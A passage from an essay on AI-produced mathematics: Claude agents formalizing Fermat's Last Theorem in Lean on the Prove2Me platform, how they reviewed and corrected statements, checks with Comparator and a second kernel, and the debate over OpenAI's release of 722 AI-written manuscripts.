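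Few research problems have all these features. A team trying to prove one difficult theorem gets no partial credit for the easy lemmas, and each lemma may depend on several others. The refutation involving laws 1729 and 817 was more like ordinary research, and it took months to find and formalize.

### The question still open

For finite magmas, one question was still open in December 2025, apart from its mirror image with the order of the operation reversed. It asks whether law 677,

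x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y))

implies law 255,

x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x

A greedy construction shows that the implication fails for magmas in general, but the magma it builds is infinite. Bolan and colleagues tentatively conjecture that there is also a finite counterexample. Five elements alone allow about 3 × 10^17 multiplication tables, so trying every table is impractical, and most of the project's other methods fail on this pair of equations. No proof or finite counterexample seems to have appeared since.

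## Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: thirty thousand statements written and checked by agents

In a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, thousands of lemmas all have to support one conclusion, whereas contributors to the Equational Theories Project could answer most of its questions independently. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the first complete Lean proof of it. Anthropic reports that the agents took 11 days and produced about six billion output tokens. The proof has 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of code, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib.

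People contributed very little to the mathematics. The only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, according to the published log of the run, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who started the project, sometimes told the agents what to prioritize, such as finishing a theorem of Barry Mazur's.

If the proof were written in ordinary prose, with the error rate of 0.1% per theorem assumed in Section 1, the chance that all 29,511 theorems were right would be about one in seven trillion. A check that caught 90% of the errors would raise that chance to 5%.

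### The plan of the proof

The agents followed a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. It supposes that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p and uses these numbers to define a curve, called the Frey curve. Three groups of results then lead to a contradiction:

- Mazur's work shows that a certain algebraic object attached to the curve does not break up into smaller ones.
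- A theorem of Langlands and Tunnell, with the methods of Wiles and Taylor, shows that the curve is modular. This means roughly that counts of its points match the coefficients of a highly symmetric function, called a modular form.
- A theorem of Kenneth Ribet shows that there must then be a modular form of an especially simple kind, and no such form exists.

Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human project to formalize the theorem, explains on his blog Xena that the agents' argument works only for primes from 17 upwards. An earlier Lean proof covers the odd primes below 37, so together the two cover every odd prime.

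### Why the first attempts failed

The first attempts began well, but the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab that helped build the platform the agents later used, reports that they also duplicated each other's work. Only about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate code, comes from these attempts.

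The team then moved to Prove2Me (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a platform that keeps a shared dependency graph. An agent posts a statement, which nobody can change afterwards. Any agent may submit a proof of it, and the proof may rely on other posted statements that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call such a proof a proof-sketch.

To prove the theorem about primes from Section 1, an agent could post the theorem and lemmas A, B and C, then submit a sketch that derives the theorem from the lemmas. Lean can check the sketch at once, because the check needs only the lemmas' statements. Other agents can work on the lemmas without reading the sketch, and can split them further. Once all three lemmas have proofs, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

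An agent that had forgotten everything or just joined could query the graph for open statements and start on one. It could also search plain-language descriptions to see whether a result already existed. Keeping statements and proofs in separate files saved computing time, because in an ordinary Lean project changing one proof can force the computer to recompile every file that depends on it. Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's developers, counted 60,475 files in the released code, with a median length of 63 lines, compared with 186 in Mathlib.

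The change from failure to success is good evidence for the platform, but it did not come from a controlled experiment. Chen and colleagues say the same of the smaller projects on Prove2Me, where they cannot separate the platform's effect from that of better models.

### Checking statements before proving them

False statements can waste more work when agents use proof-sketches. Suppose an agent posts the false lemma from Section 1, that every number above 1 with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1. Another agent can use it in a sketch that Lean accepts, and a third can build on the result. Their reasoning is valid, but it doesn't prove anything because the lemma it depends on is false and can never be proved. Chen and colleagues write that a statement that silently departs from its source "contaminates everything above it".

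On Prove2Me, people normally check only a small core: the main theorem, the definitions it uses and a list of milestone lemmas. To help them, an agent translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the source, and the person then compares the translation with the source. Chen and colleagues want people to do this check because automatic checks are still unreliable. They cite an audit by Pauline Bourigault and colleagues in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to their sources.

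The agents in the Fermat run mostly checked each other. Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually reviewed whether it was true as written, and they caught several false ones this way. One review on the second day concerned a claim that the curve

y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15

has exactly two points with rational coordinates, apart from the point at infinity. The reviewer tried x = 5 and y = 9. The left side is 81 + 9 = 90, and the right side is 125 + 25 − 45 − 15 = 90, so the point is on the curve. For the claim that there were no points besides this one and (5, −10), it relied on published tables that it remembered.

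Agents can also settle a disagreement by submitting a formal disproof. In an earlier project on the platform, one agent based a sketch on a lemma that another agent then disproved. The first agent added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof.

### Errors in the log

Claude chose most of the excerpts in Anthropic's log, and Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematics in them. The excerpts are therefore useful for seeing how errors arose and who caught them, but not for estimating how common errors were.

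On the third day, an agent was planning a proof that used functions written as infinite series. It assumed that the denominators of the coefficients in any one series stay below some limit. Another agent pointed out that this was wrong, and the first agent checked a simple example and found coefficients with p, p², p³ and so on in the denominator. It dropped the plan but noted that the statement it was trying to prove might still be true.

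At 10:10 am on the ninth day, an agent found that a posted statement was false. By 12:54 pm the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch above it. Nobody can edit a statement on Prove2Me, so correcting one means posting a new statement and rewriting the sketches that used the old one. The log's labels include a third edition of one statement and a sixth version of another, so the agents apparently did this often. The dependency graph lists the sketches that need attention, whereas group theorists had no such list when Mazet corrected the multiplier of M22.

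On the eleventh day, a reviewer approved a false lemma after giving a general argument for one case. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove the lemma.

Two more errors that day involved cancellation. A simpler example with angles shows what went wrong. Let f leave every angle unchanged, and let g add 180°. Applying f to an angle θ and then doubling gives 2θ. Applying g and then doubling gives 2θ + 360°, which is the same direction. The results are equal even though f and g are different, so we cannot cancel the doubling when it comes last. We can cancel it when it comes first, because every angle is the double of some angle, so two functions that agree on all doubled angles agree everywhere.

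At 5:51 pm an agent writing its own statements tried to cancel a multiplication on the wrong side, noticed the mistake, and rearranged the calculation so that the multiplication came first. At 8:25 pm a reviewer realized, only after a third agent objected, that it had made the same mistake when it passed another agent's lemma. It then found that the lemma also failed to require both functions to respect addition. That requirement would have made the cancellation valid, but a function that adds a fixed amount, like g, does not meet it. With about an hour and a half left in the run, the reviewer decided to post a correction.

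All the agents ran on the same model, so their errors in cancelling on the wrong side could be correlated. But the agent that objected ran on that model too, so copies of one model do not always miss the same thing, perhaps because they approach a statement with different tasks and examples in mind.

None of these errors could have made the final theorem false, because Lean would have rejected any proof of a false lemma. If the reviewers had missed them all, agents would have spent hours or days trying to prove false statements. Statement review therefore mainly saved work in this run. A team that writes its proofs in prose needs review much more, since an agent asked to prove a false lemma may return a plausible argument for it.

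### Wrong estimates of difficulty

The agents also misjudged how long work would take. On the fourth day, one agent was checking a lemma that another had estimated would take a few days, and realized that the proof needed Ribet's theorem, which the project's plan estimated would take months. There was a shortcut for the Frey curve, but not for the more general curves that the lemma covered. The dependence on Ribet's theorem appeared only in the idea for the lemma's proof, not in its statement.

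Other estimates were far too pessimistic. On the morning of the fifth day, the estimate in the shared plan for the rest of Mazur's part was one to three weeks, but the agents finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step expected to take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because the agent had already written the hard part for another purpose.

An estimate that is too high may lead a team to put off an easy lemma. Underestimating is more dangerous, because a lead agent may assign the lemma to one child and plan everything else around getting it back soon. The shortcut for the Frey curve also shows why teams on projects like this may be tempted to narrow a lemma to the one case the main theorem needs. Doing so can turn months of work into days, but the result is less useful to anyone else.

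### What "Proved" meant

The platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved just after 10 pm on 17 August. Within half an hour, a member of the team asked in the group chat whether the whole theorem was formalized. An agent replied that the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

It was right to be careful, because Prove2Me compiles each proof against only the statements of its children. Lean had checked every piece, but had not yet checked them as one proof. Consider two lemmas:

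- Lemma F says that 0 = 1. *Proof:* lemma G says that 1 = 0, so 0 = 1.
- Lemma G says that 1 = 0. *Proof:* lemma F says that 0 = 1, so 1 = 0.

Both lemmas are false, but each proof is valid if we assume the other lemma, and each would compile separately. A platform that marks a statement as proved only after its children are proved would never mark either one. But this protection depends on the platform's records being correct, not on Lean.

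A circle can also arise between true lemmas, because Prove2Me allows a statement to have several proofs. Suppose lemma A has two proofs, a sound one that doesn't depend on lemma B and another that uses B, while B's only proof uses A. Both lemmas are properly proved, but someone who copied the collection and kept only the proof of A that uses B would be left with a circle.

The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. According to the plan in the agent's message, this check would confirm that each proof matched its posted statement and assumed only Lean's three standard axioms and the children it had declared. It would also confirm that the dependency graph had no cycles and that every branch ended in something proved.

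A day later the team built everything as a single Lean project, which the agent had expected to take about a week. Lean does not allow circular imports, so this build ruled out circularity in a second way. It would also have failed if the final theorem had depended on an extra axiom or a missing proof. Unlike Flyspeck and the Equational Theories Project, the Fermat proof leaves no connection between separately checked parts outside the proof checker.

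### The comparator and the second kernel

A complete proof may still be a proof of the wrong statement. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. That error would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If it required n to be a multiple of 4, for example, agents could prove it with an argument that Fermat knew.

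To rule this out, the team used Comparator (Section 1), which takes a trusted file with the statement alone and a second file that repeats it with the submitted proof. Lean's *Comparator* describes the main steps:

1. Build each file in a sandbox, which prevents the submitted code from interfering with the rest of the computer.
2. Check that the statement and every definition it uses are the same in both files.
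3. Check that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
4. Run the whole submission through Lean's kernel again.

The trusted file for Fermat's Last Theorem imported only Mathlib, so none of the agents' own definitions could change what the final statement meant, even if they had defined "modular" incorrectly. To know what the 13 million lines prove, a reader has to understand one line about whole numbers and trust Mathlib's definitions of addition and powers.

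Most theorems take much more to state. Buzzard's example is a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom had announced by November 2026. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. When he wrote, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is reasonable evidence, since omitting a sporadic group from the list would make the theorem false and impossible to prove, but it is weaker evidence that every definition is exactly what a group theorist would expect.

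Comparator also relies on Lean's kernel, so the Fermat team ran the proof through nanoda, a separate version of the kernel written in another programming language, with small changes for speed. Nanoda accepted everything. Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who helped to create the proof checker Isabelle, doubts that a second kernel is worth the trouble. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. The false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 also got past a slightly old version of nanoda.

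de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, replies that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each program, so the second checker did make an error harder. This seems the better argument, provided that people keep both programs up to date. A bug that agents hit by accident is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in a program that somebody else wrote. Deliberate exploitation is a different risk, but Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen any agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. Since October, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean has included four additional kernels, and one of them comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction.

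Buzzard repeated the main checks himself. His own computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a 96-core machine, where he compiled the code and ran Comparator successfully. A full build there takes just under six hours, or about 560 core-hours. That is much less than the 5,000 processor-hours the Flyspeck team needed for its inequalities, but few mathematicians have a computer that could run the build.

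### A correct proof that is hard to use

Buzzard wrote that the work "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically, because he was already 99.9% sure that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was sound and the agents had followed the early literature closely. But he was impressed that they could formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, when he has £1 million and five years for his own project.

About two weeks after the run, the team asked Claude what might keep the proof out of Mathlib. The log reproduces Claude's answer, which is unusually frank about the drawbacks.

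The first problem is that people cannot read the proof as mathematics. The agents' notes mixed mathematical explanations with bookkeeping, and the team removed them all before release, which is distillation loss on a large scale. Buzzard's project had already run into Roby's faulty lemma, and the agents may well have come across smaller gaps in the papers they followed. If an agent worked around one, a reader of the released code would have trouble telling.

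The second problem is duplication. About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement in another proof file word for word, and about a fifth of the lines are exact copies. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The arrangement that made the project possible probably also caused the duplication. Agents could search the posted statements, but the proof files also contained about 533,000 helper lemmas. An agent that needed one of these had no easy way to find it in another agent's file, so it wrote the lemma again.

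Lean checks every copy, so duplication does not make the proof less reliable. Duplication would be more harmful in work without a proof checker. If an agent corrected a mistake in one of 300 copies of a lemma, the other 299 would still be wrong, and a dependency graph would not connect the copies.

Many of the important theorems are also narrower than their names suggest. The results named after Ribet, Wiles, Mazur, and Langlands and Tunnell are special cases that are strong enough for this argument. The project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems.

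In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) examined some of these differences, using one AI agent to compare the Lean code with the papers and a second to challenge the first agent's report. In the exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, a modular curve is one with certain equivalent geometric properties, while in the Lean code it is one for which certain counts match the coefficients of a modular form. Asher did not find a formal proof connecting the two descriptions. The difference has no effect on Fermat's Last Theorem, and Asher found no mathematical error in the papers or the code, but a mathematician who wanted the geometric result could not take it directly from this proof. The Lean statement of the final theorem has excellent fidelity, but the fidelity of many supporting theorems is uncertain.

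Finally, the files are fragile. When the team moved the proof from one version of Lean to another, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files changed, and 5,672 needed individual repairs. Nearly a third of the code, by bytes, is generated text that keeps each proof's surroundings fixed. More than 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, compared with only two of Mathlib's own files.

In March, before the run, Testa (2026) described similar faults in the lecture slides *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project*. Testa called AI formalizations verbose, too narrow and "essentially unusable", and said such code could not scale to the classification of finite simple groups. The description fits the Fermat proof quite well, but the forecast was too pessimistic. The agents built a proof thousands of theorems deep on their own work, and Axiom's proof of the classification also rests on a library that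 AI systems wrote. Agents can evidently build on code that people would find very hard to use.

Moving the useful parts into Mathlib would take a lot of human work. Mathlib's maintainers already have more than 2,600 proposed changes waiting, and they expect contributors to understand everything an AI model has written for them. In that respect, the bottleneck in verification is now the quality of the library rather than the proofs. Buzzard still plans to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to produce a document in which people can explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will produce such a document.

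### A thousand agents in November

In a second experiment, a team of 1,000 agents produced a proof in 28.7 hours. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that the team used a third as many output tokens as the first run and that its proof was a seventh as long, which puts it at a little under two million lines. No researcher directed the work, and the agents did not use Prove2Me.

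The team was a simple hierarchy of one lead agent and 999 helpers. The lead's instructions were to divide the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers' were to expect work from the lead and ask it if a task was unclear. Each agent had its own isolated computer with Lean and Mathlib but no internet access. Agents submitted their proofs to a shared repository, where a grading program checked them. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. The lead received 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each with some encouragement to continue.

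The agents did not start from nothing. They received:

- 60 statements to prove, made up of the final theorem and 59 milestones, each with a one-line description;
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route;
- the definitions that the statements used;
- 47 lemmas that the first run had already proved.

The agents had a large advantage in November because they knew from the start which 59 intermediate results would lead to the theorem. In August, much of the difficulty lay in finding statements that were true, strong enough for the next step and based on workable definitions. The November agents could still write false lemmas of their own, but such an error would normally affect only the work between two milestones, since the milestones had already been checked to fit together.

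The result also shows that the Prove2Me platform was not essential, since a general-purpose database and a code repository were enough for the second team. But that team's agents still had a shared record of who was doing what and what was finished, which the failed attempts before August seem to have lacked. They also had a newer model and better starting material, so we can't tell how much each of these three contributed to the improvement. A clearer test would give the 1,000 agents only the published papers and the one-line goal, and leave them to find the 59 milestones themselves.

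## OpenAI's October 2026 release: more proofs than mathematicians can read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. This gave mathematicians far more to check than the Fermat agents' work, where anyone who wants to know what was proved has to check one line about whole numbers. One of OpenAI's results is that five colours are not enough to colour the plane if any two points exactly one unit apart must have different colours. Others belong to number theory, algebra, geometry and computer science.

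### How OpenAI produced and checked the results

The proofs came from a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used roughly as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. According to the company, as reported by Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, most results took a single prompt to a single agent. The release was therefore not the work of a hierarchical team, but some of the manuscripts rely on others, so an error can spread among them as it would in a team.

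The model made progress on 372 problems, about 9% of the roughly 4,000 it had to work on, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that, by OpenAI's count, the model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. They add that OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten results. For the others, readers cannot see what the model tried first or which steps gave it trouble, which a child agent's report also leaves out.

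In its announcement, OpenAI mentions Lean versions of "many" of the proofs and promises more. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which relays a report in The Verge, gives the company's own figure of 300 manuscripts out of 719 (42%) with Lean proofs of their main results. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, give the number as 162 papers, but 162 is 44% of 372, so they may have mistaken a count of problems for a count of papers.

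The share of results with Lean proofs had fallen as the releases grew. In February, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. On 1 August it published ten more results in 249 pages, all with Lean proofs, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of both the manuscripts and the formal proofs. The October repository instead carries a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website.

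### One sign error, three withdrawn manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error in one of them invalidated an argument there and a construction that the other two used. Two of the three withdrawn manuscripts had therefore inherited their errors, compared with two of the eight incorrect results in Lamport's small sample of published papers. A complete Lean proof of the first manuscript would have exposed the error, because a step with the wrong sign would not have compiled.

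The company also revised 14 other manuscripts. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report from a Chinese finance site, lists the changes: repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and one outdated citation. The three withdrawals out of 722 (0.4%) don't establish the error rate, because hardly anyone had read the manuscripts by then.

Some results need checking more urgently than others. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for a method that can tell whether a given equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that there is none. A 62-page manuscript in the release answers the same question for fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, it depends on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed at the time. If either is wrong, one of the most important results in the collection loses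 its proof. It therefore makes sense to start reading with the results that have no Lean proof and that other manuscripts use.

### Twenty-eight years of reading

Suppose that a specialist needs two weeks to check one manuscript. Then

722 × 2 weeks = 1,444 weeks ≈ 28 years

So 28 people could finish in a year if they did nothing else and never needed a second opinion. In practice the work would take more people, because the manuscripts cover 17 branches of mathematics and an expert in one is little use as a referee in most of the others. The second round of First Proof (Section 1) had 30 referees for 39 submissions. At that ratio, this release would need about 555 referees.

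Producing the results took far less time. At three hours each, the 372 solutions add up to about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro, or 46 days for one user running it continuously, not counting time spent on problems the model did not solve.

Lean proofs can reduce the time needed for checking. Suppose a specialist can check the statement of a formalized result in one working day. The 300 manuscripts with Lean proofs would then take 300 days, while the other 422 would still take ten working days each, or 4,220 days. The total would fall from 28 years to about 17, with 93% of that time spent on manuscripts without Lean proofs. If every manuscript had a Lean proof, the total would be less than three years.

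One day is a guess, and the actual time varies enormously between theorems. Leech and colleagues describe a 199-page proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The theorem's statement in Lean is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so a number theorist could check it in minutes. Stating the classification of finite simple groups takes 5,600 lines (Section 6), and checking those might well take longer than two weeks.

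### What is left to check

With a Lean proof, readers no longer have to verify the steps, but they still have to compare the open problem with the theorem in the manuscript, and that theorem with the one in Lean. For example, a conjecture might cover spaces of every dimension, while the manuscript proves it from dimension 3 upwards and the Lean file only from dimension 4. Both theorems would be true and their proofs valid, but a reader who saw the conjecture's name and a Lean badge would wrongly think the full conjecture had been verified. More than a quarter of the problems in the release are solved only in special cases, so the first comparison matters even when the manuscript states its limits clearly.

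Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The number of mismatches is hard to estimate. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* had corrected about one statement in 26, and at that rate about 12 of 300 statements would be wrong. The audit by Bourigault and colleagues (Section 6) found more than half of the proved statements unfaithful, which would mean about 170 of 300. Neither sample is much like OpenAI's release, and the two figures are too far apart to rely on either. Quanta Magazine reports that a paper from Meta claimed in May to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but the result was full of errors.

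A careful audit is possible, but it takes an expert some time. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes such an audit of a theorem from quantum complexity theory. Agents wrote all the Lean code. An author of the original paper then went through the final theorem with the team, tracing every definition down to Lean's basic terms. They looked in particular for a conclusion weaker than the original or a hypothesis that the original did not have, either of which Lean would accept.

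The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think that checks of this sort have no natural end. Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces,

corners − edges + faces = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cubical hole sealed inside has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and the same calculation gives 4. Euler did not exclude such solids because the concepts he needed did not exist in 1750, and mathematicians took another century to settle on a suitable definition. DeMillo and Lipton infer that a flawless formal proof may concern the wrong objects.

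That can happen, but a proof checker can also expose a definition that is too broad. If Euler had written a definition that allowed the cube with the hole, no proof of his formula could have compiled, and he would have had to find out why. The checker would have missed only a definition that was too narrow. Human readers accepted both the formula and the loose definition for years.

### A verified proof that people had to write again

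Early in 2026, a system called AxiomProver proved a new estimate in number theory and checked the proof in Lean, given only the statement in ordinary language. The estimate is the main step in *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), which concerns a property of primes first studied in connection with Fermat's Last Theorem. The paper reports that the system's proofs do not, at first glance, resemble the published argument, and that writing a paper from Lean files "is not a matter of reformatting". A person still had to work out an explanation after Lean had verified the estimate. The paper also states that the check did not cover the deep older theorems that connect the estimate to the result in the title.

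OpenAI's results come with prose manuscripts, which should make them easier to follow than the Lean proofs alone. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares 96 Lean projects from the release with Mathlib. One of its measurements concerns intermediate claims, which can shorten a proof that uses them more than once. If a claim takes 100 lines to prove and 5 to apply, a proof that needs it ten times takes 150 lines with the claim and 1,000 if it repeats the argument each time. A proof that needs it only once takes 105 lines with the claim and 100 without it. Aryal found that intermediate claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer, compared with 13% in Mathlib.

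The released proofs also contained more repetition than those in Mathlib. Proofs can be shortened by proving each repeated piece once and reusing it. The released proofs achieved 31% of the shortening possible this way, compared with 73% in Mathlib. Part of the difference comes from automated tactics, which are small programs that fill in routine steps, but among proofs that use none, the figures are still 55% and 86%.

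This is indirect evidence about readability, because Aryal measured the formal proofs that Lean checks, not the prose, and a claim used only once can still help a reader by marking a stage in the argument. But mathematicians often learn a subject through its reusable lemmas, and these proofs seem to have fewer lemmas worth learning.

### Is an unread proof a proof?

In 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a proof is only one step towards confidence in a theorem. People come to believe the theorem after others have read the proof, criticized it, generalized it and used its ideas elsewhere. DeMillo and Lipton now apply this argument to OpenAI's release, which they call industrial pollution. Producing a manuscript takes almost no effort and reading one takes a great deal, so a large enough supply will use up everyone's attention before they can separate the good from the bad. In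 their view, a machine-checked proof that nobody can read does not function as a proof, because it conveys only whether it was verified.

The argument about attention is sound, as the 28 years illustrate, but the social process has a poor record of detecting errors. Readers missed the mistake in Voevodsky's lemma and the gap in Mason's typescript for years. Quanta Magazine reports that the company Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification. Readers had had decades to find these errors, which were minor and correctable.

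The same article describes a proof on which human readers had reached no clear verdict. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes. The first version had problems, which Helfgott believed he had fixed, but the argument eventually took more than 500 pages. By 10 November 2026 there was a formal proof. Just knowing that the theorem was correct was very useful to anyone who had wondered for 13 years whether to rely on it.

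DeMillo and Lipton also object that a proof checker is itself software that somebody has to trust, and they point to the Lean bugs of summer 2026. They add that a false statement in a shared library would allow a proof of anything. Both points are correct, but a fault in a checker is much easier to recover from than a fault in a referee. After fixing the bug, people can run all 300 proofs again overnight or over a few weeks, depending on their size, which they cannot do with a referee's judgment. DeMillo and Lipton's prediction that provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems was out of date when they published it, because agents had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in August.

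They have a stronger case about understanding. A similar debate began in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by using a computer to check more cases than any person could. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that humans devised the plan for reducing the problem to those cases. Even mathematicians who disliked the proof knew why it worked. With OpenAI's results, someone has to work out the plan from the manuscript.

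This is evidently possible for some of the manuscripts. Within four days, Leech and colleagues could say that the zeta manuscript develops a new sieve, a technique for counting primes, and makes two existing methods of comparison compatible. They could also name a follow-up paper. A graduate student could take an idea from that, which is the test DeMillo and Lipton propose. Their description of the manuscripts as unreadable mazes is too sweeping, though it may fit many of those nobody has discussed.

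Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, takes a more moderate view in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes a claim that Lean has verified, but regards this as "basically an appeal to authority". To know that the claim is true, Friedman has to study the proof and become personally convinced. The essay borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries and fails to picture a line that meets the circle in three points sees why the claim is true. Lean can carry out the sceptic's part of this exercise, but a person who only reads the result does not gain that understanding.

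The distinction between knowledge and belief is useful, but the standard for knowledge is very strict. Hardly anyone has worked through all of the classification of finite simple groups or the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By this standard, most mathematicians only believe these results, as they do most of the theorems they cite. Friedman says that mathematicians, unlike most thinkers, have the luxury of doubting everything until they are convinced. With 722 manuscripts, they can do that only for the few they choose to read. For the rest, a Lean proof whose statement experts have audited is a better authority than the usual one, a journal's decision based on one to three referees.

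Buzzard is more optimistic about keeping up. In a passage that Quanta Magazine quotes, he infers from the 11-day Fermat run that AI systems will in future formalize new research as it appears. Journals could then ask for a Lean proof with each submission, and referees could judge whether the result is new, important and well explained instead of checking the proof, as the Kepler referees had to.

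He is probably right about the work per paper, but whether the total falls depends on how many papers there are. If refereeing each one takes a day instead of two weeks, 28 years of refereeing covers 7,220 manuscripts instead of 722, and a company that solves hundreds of problems at three hours each could supply that many. Formalization also does little to reduce the time it takes to understand an argument. The bottleneck would move from verification to understanding, where DeMillo and Lipton think the problem was all along.

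Tao also worries, as do DeMillo and Lipton, that undigested machine solutions may discourage people from looking for a more illuminating route. Contributors to the Equational Theories Project suspected that their early use of automated provers had this effect. DeMillo and Lipton disagree with Tao about the past. Tao thinks that mathematicians traditionally put too much weight on solving problems and too little on explaining the solutions. DeMillo and Lipton reply that mathematicians have often honoured second proofs, such as the elementary proof of the prime number theorem that Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg found half a century after the first proof. Their reply is fair, but it weakens their own case, because if a proof that few people find satisfying leaves room for a better one, so does an unreadable machine proof.

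### Who decides what gets read

OpenAI made the first selection by choosing the problems and deciding which results to publish, but it could not make anyone read them. According to Signal Desk, more than three dozen mathematicians gave The Verge their reactions, using words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal". An advocacy group of professional mathematicians said in a statement on 7 October that they had not asked for this work, and urged colleagues to stop working with the company. Tao reposted the statement, 金融界 reports.

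Volunteers seem to have done most of the sorting since then. The guide on Fortnow's website covers 103 of the 372 groups of results, with 188 papers, mainly in theoretical computer science and combinatorics, and marks the ones with Lean proofs. A reader in those fields can use it to pick out a few papers in an afternoon. Leech and colleagues mention another list, an AI-generated ranking of the 500 most important open problems, 90 of which the release addresses. Readers who follow that ranking are relying on one model's output to choose which of another model's results to read.

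DeMillo and Lipton want OpenAI to do this work. They propose that the company pick one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send somebody who can explain the proof and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so the talk would not certify the proof, and the audience could miss an error, as Voevodsky's did. But the talk would show whether anyone at the company understands the result, and requiring one would limit the supply of proofs to those people can present.

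OpenAI has consulted mathematicians, but it has set the terms of the consultation. It says it used the recommendations of an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in planning the release, and that it is looking for a community-run place to host the results. An earlier programme, described in OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, offers 100,000 researchers at selected institutions free access to its models. DeMillo and Lipton wrote in November that experts were reportedly screening selected manuscripts, and they objected that the reviewers were hand-picked and knew what outcome the company expected. This differs from journal review, where the editor who chooses the referees does not usually own the paper.

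The company has also promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major results produced by AI. This funding would pay for the scarcest resource, experts' time to understand an argument and explain it to others. It would also give OpenAI a second way to influence what mathematicians read, unless somebody else chooses the topics.

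## Experiments that follow errors and lost facts through teams of agents

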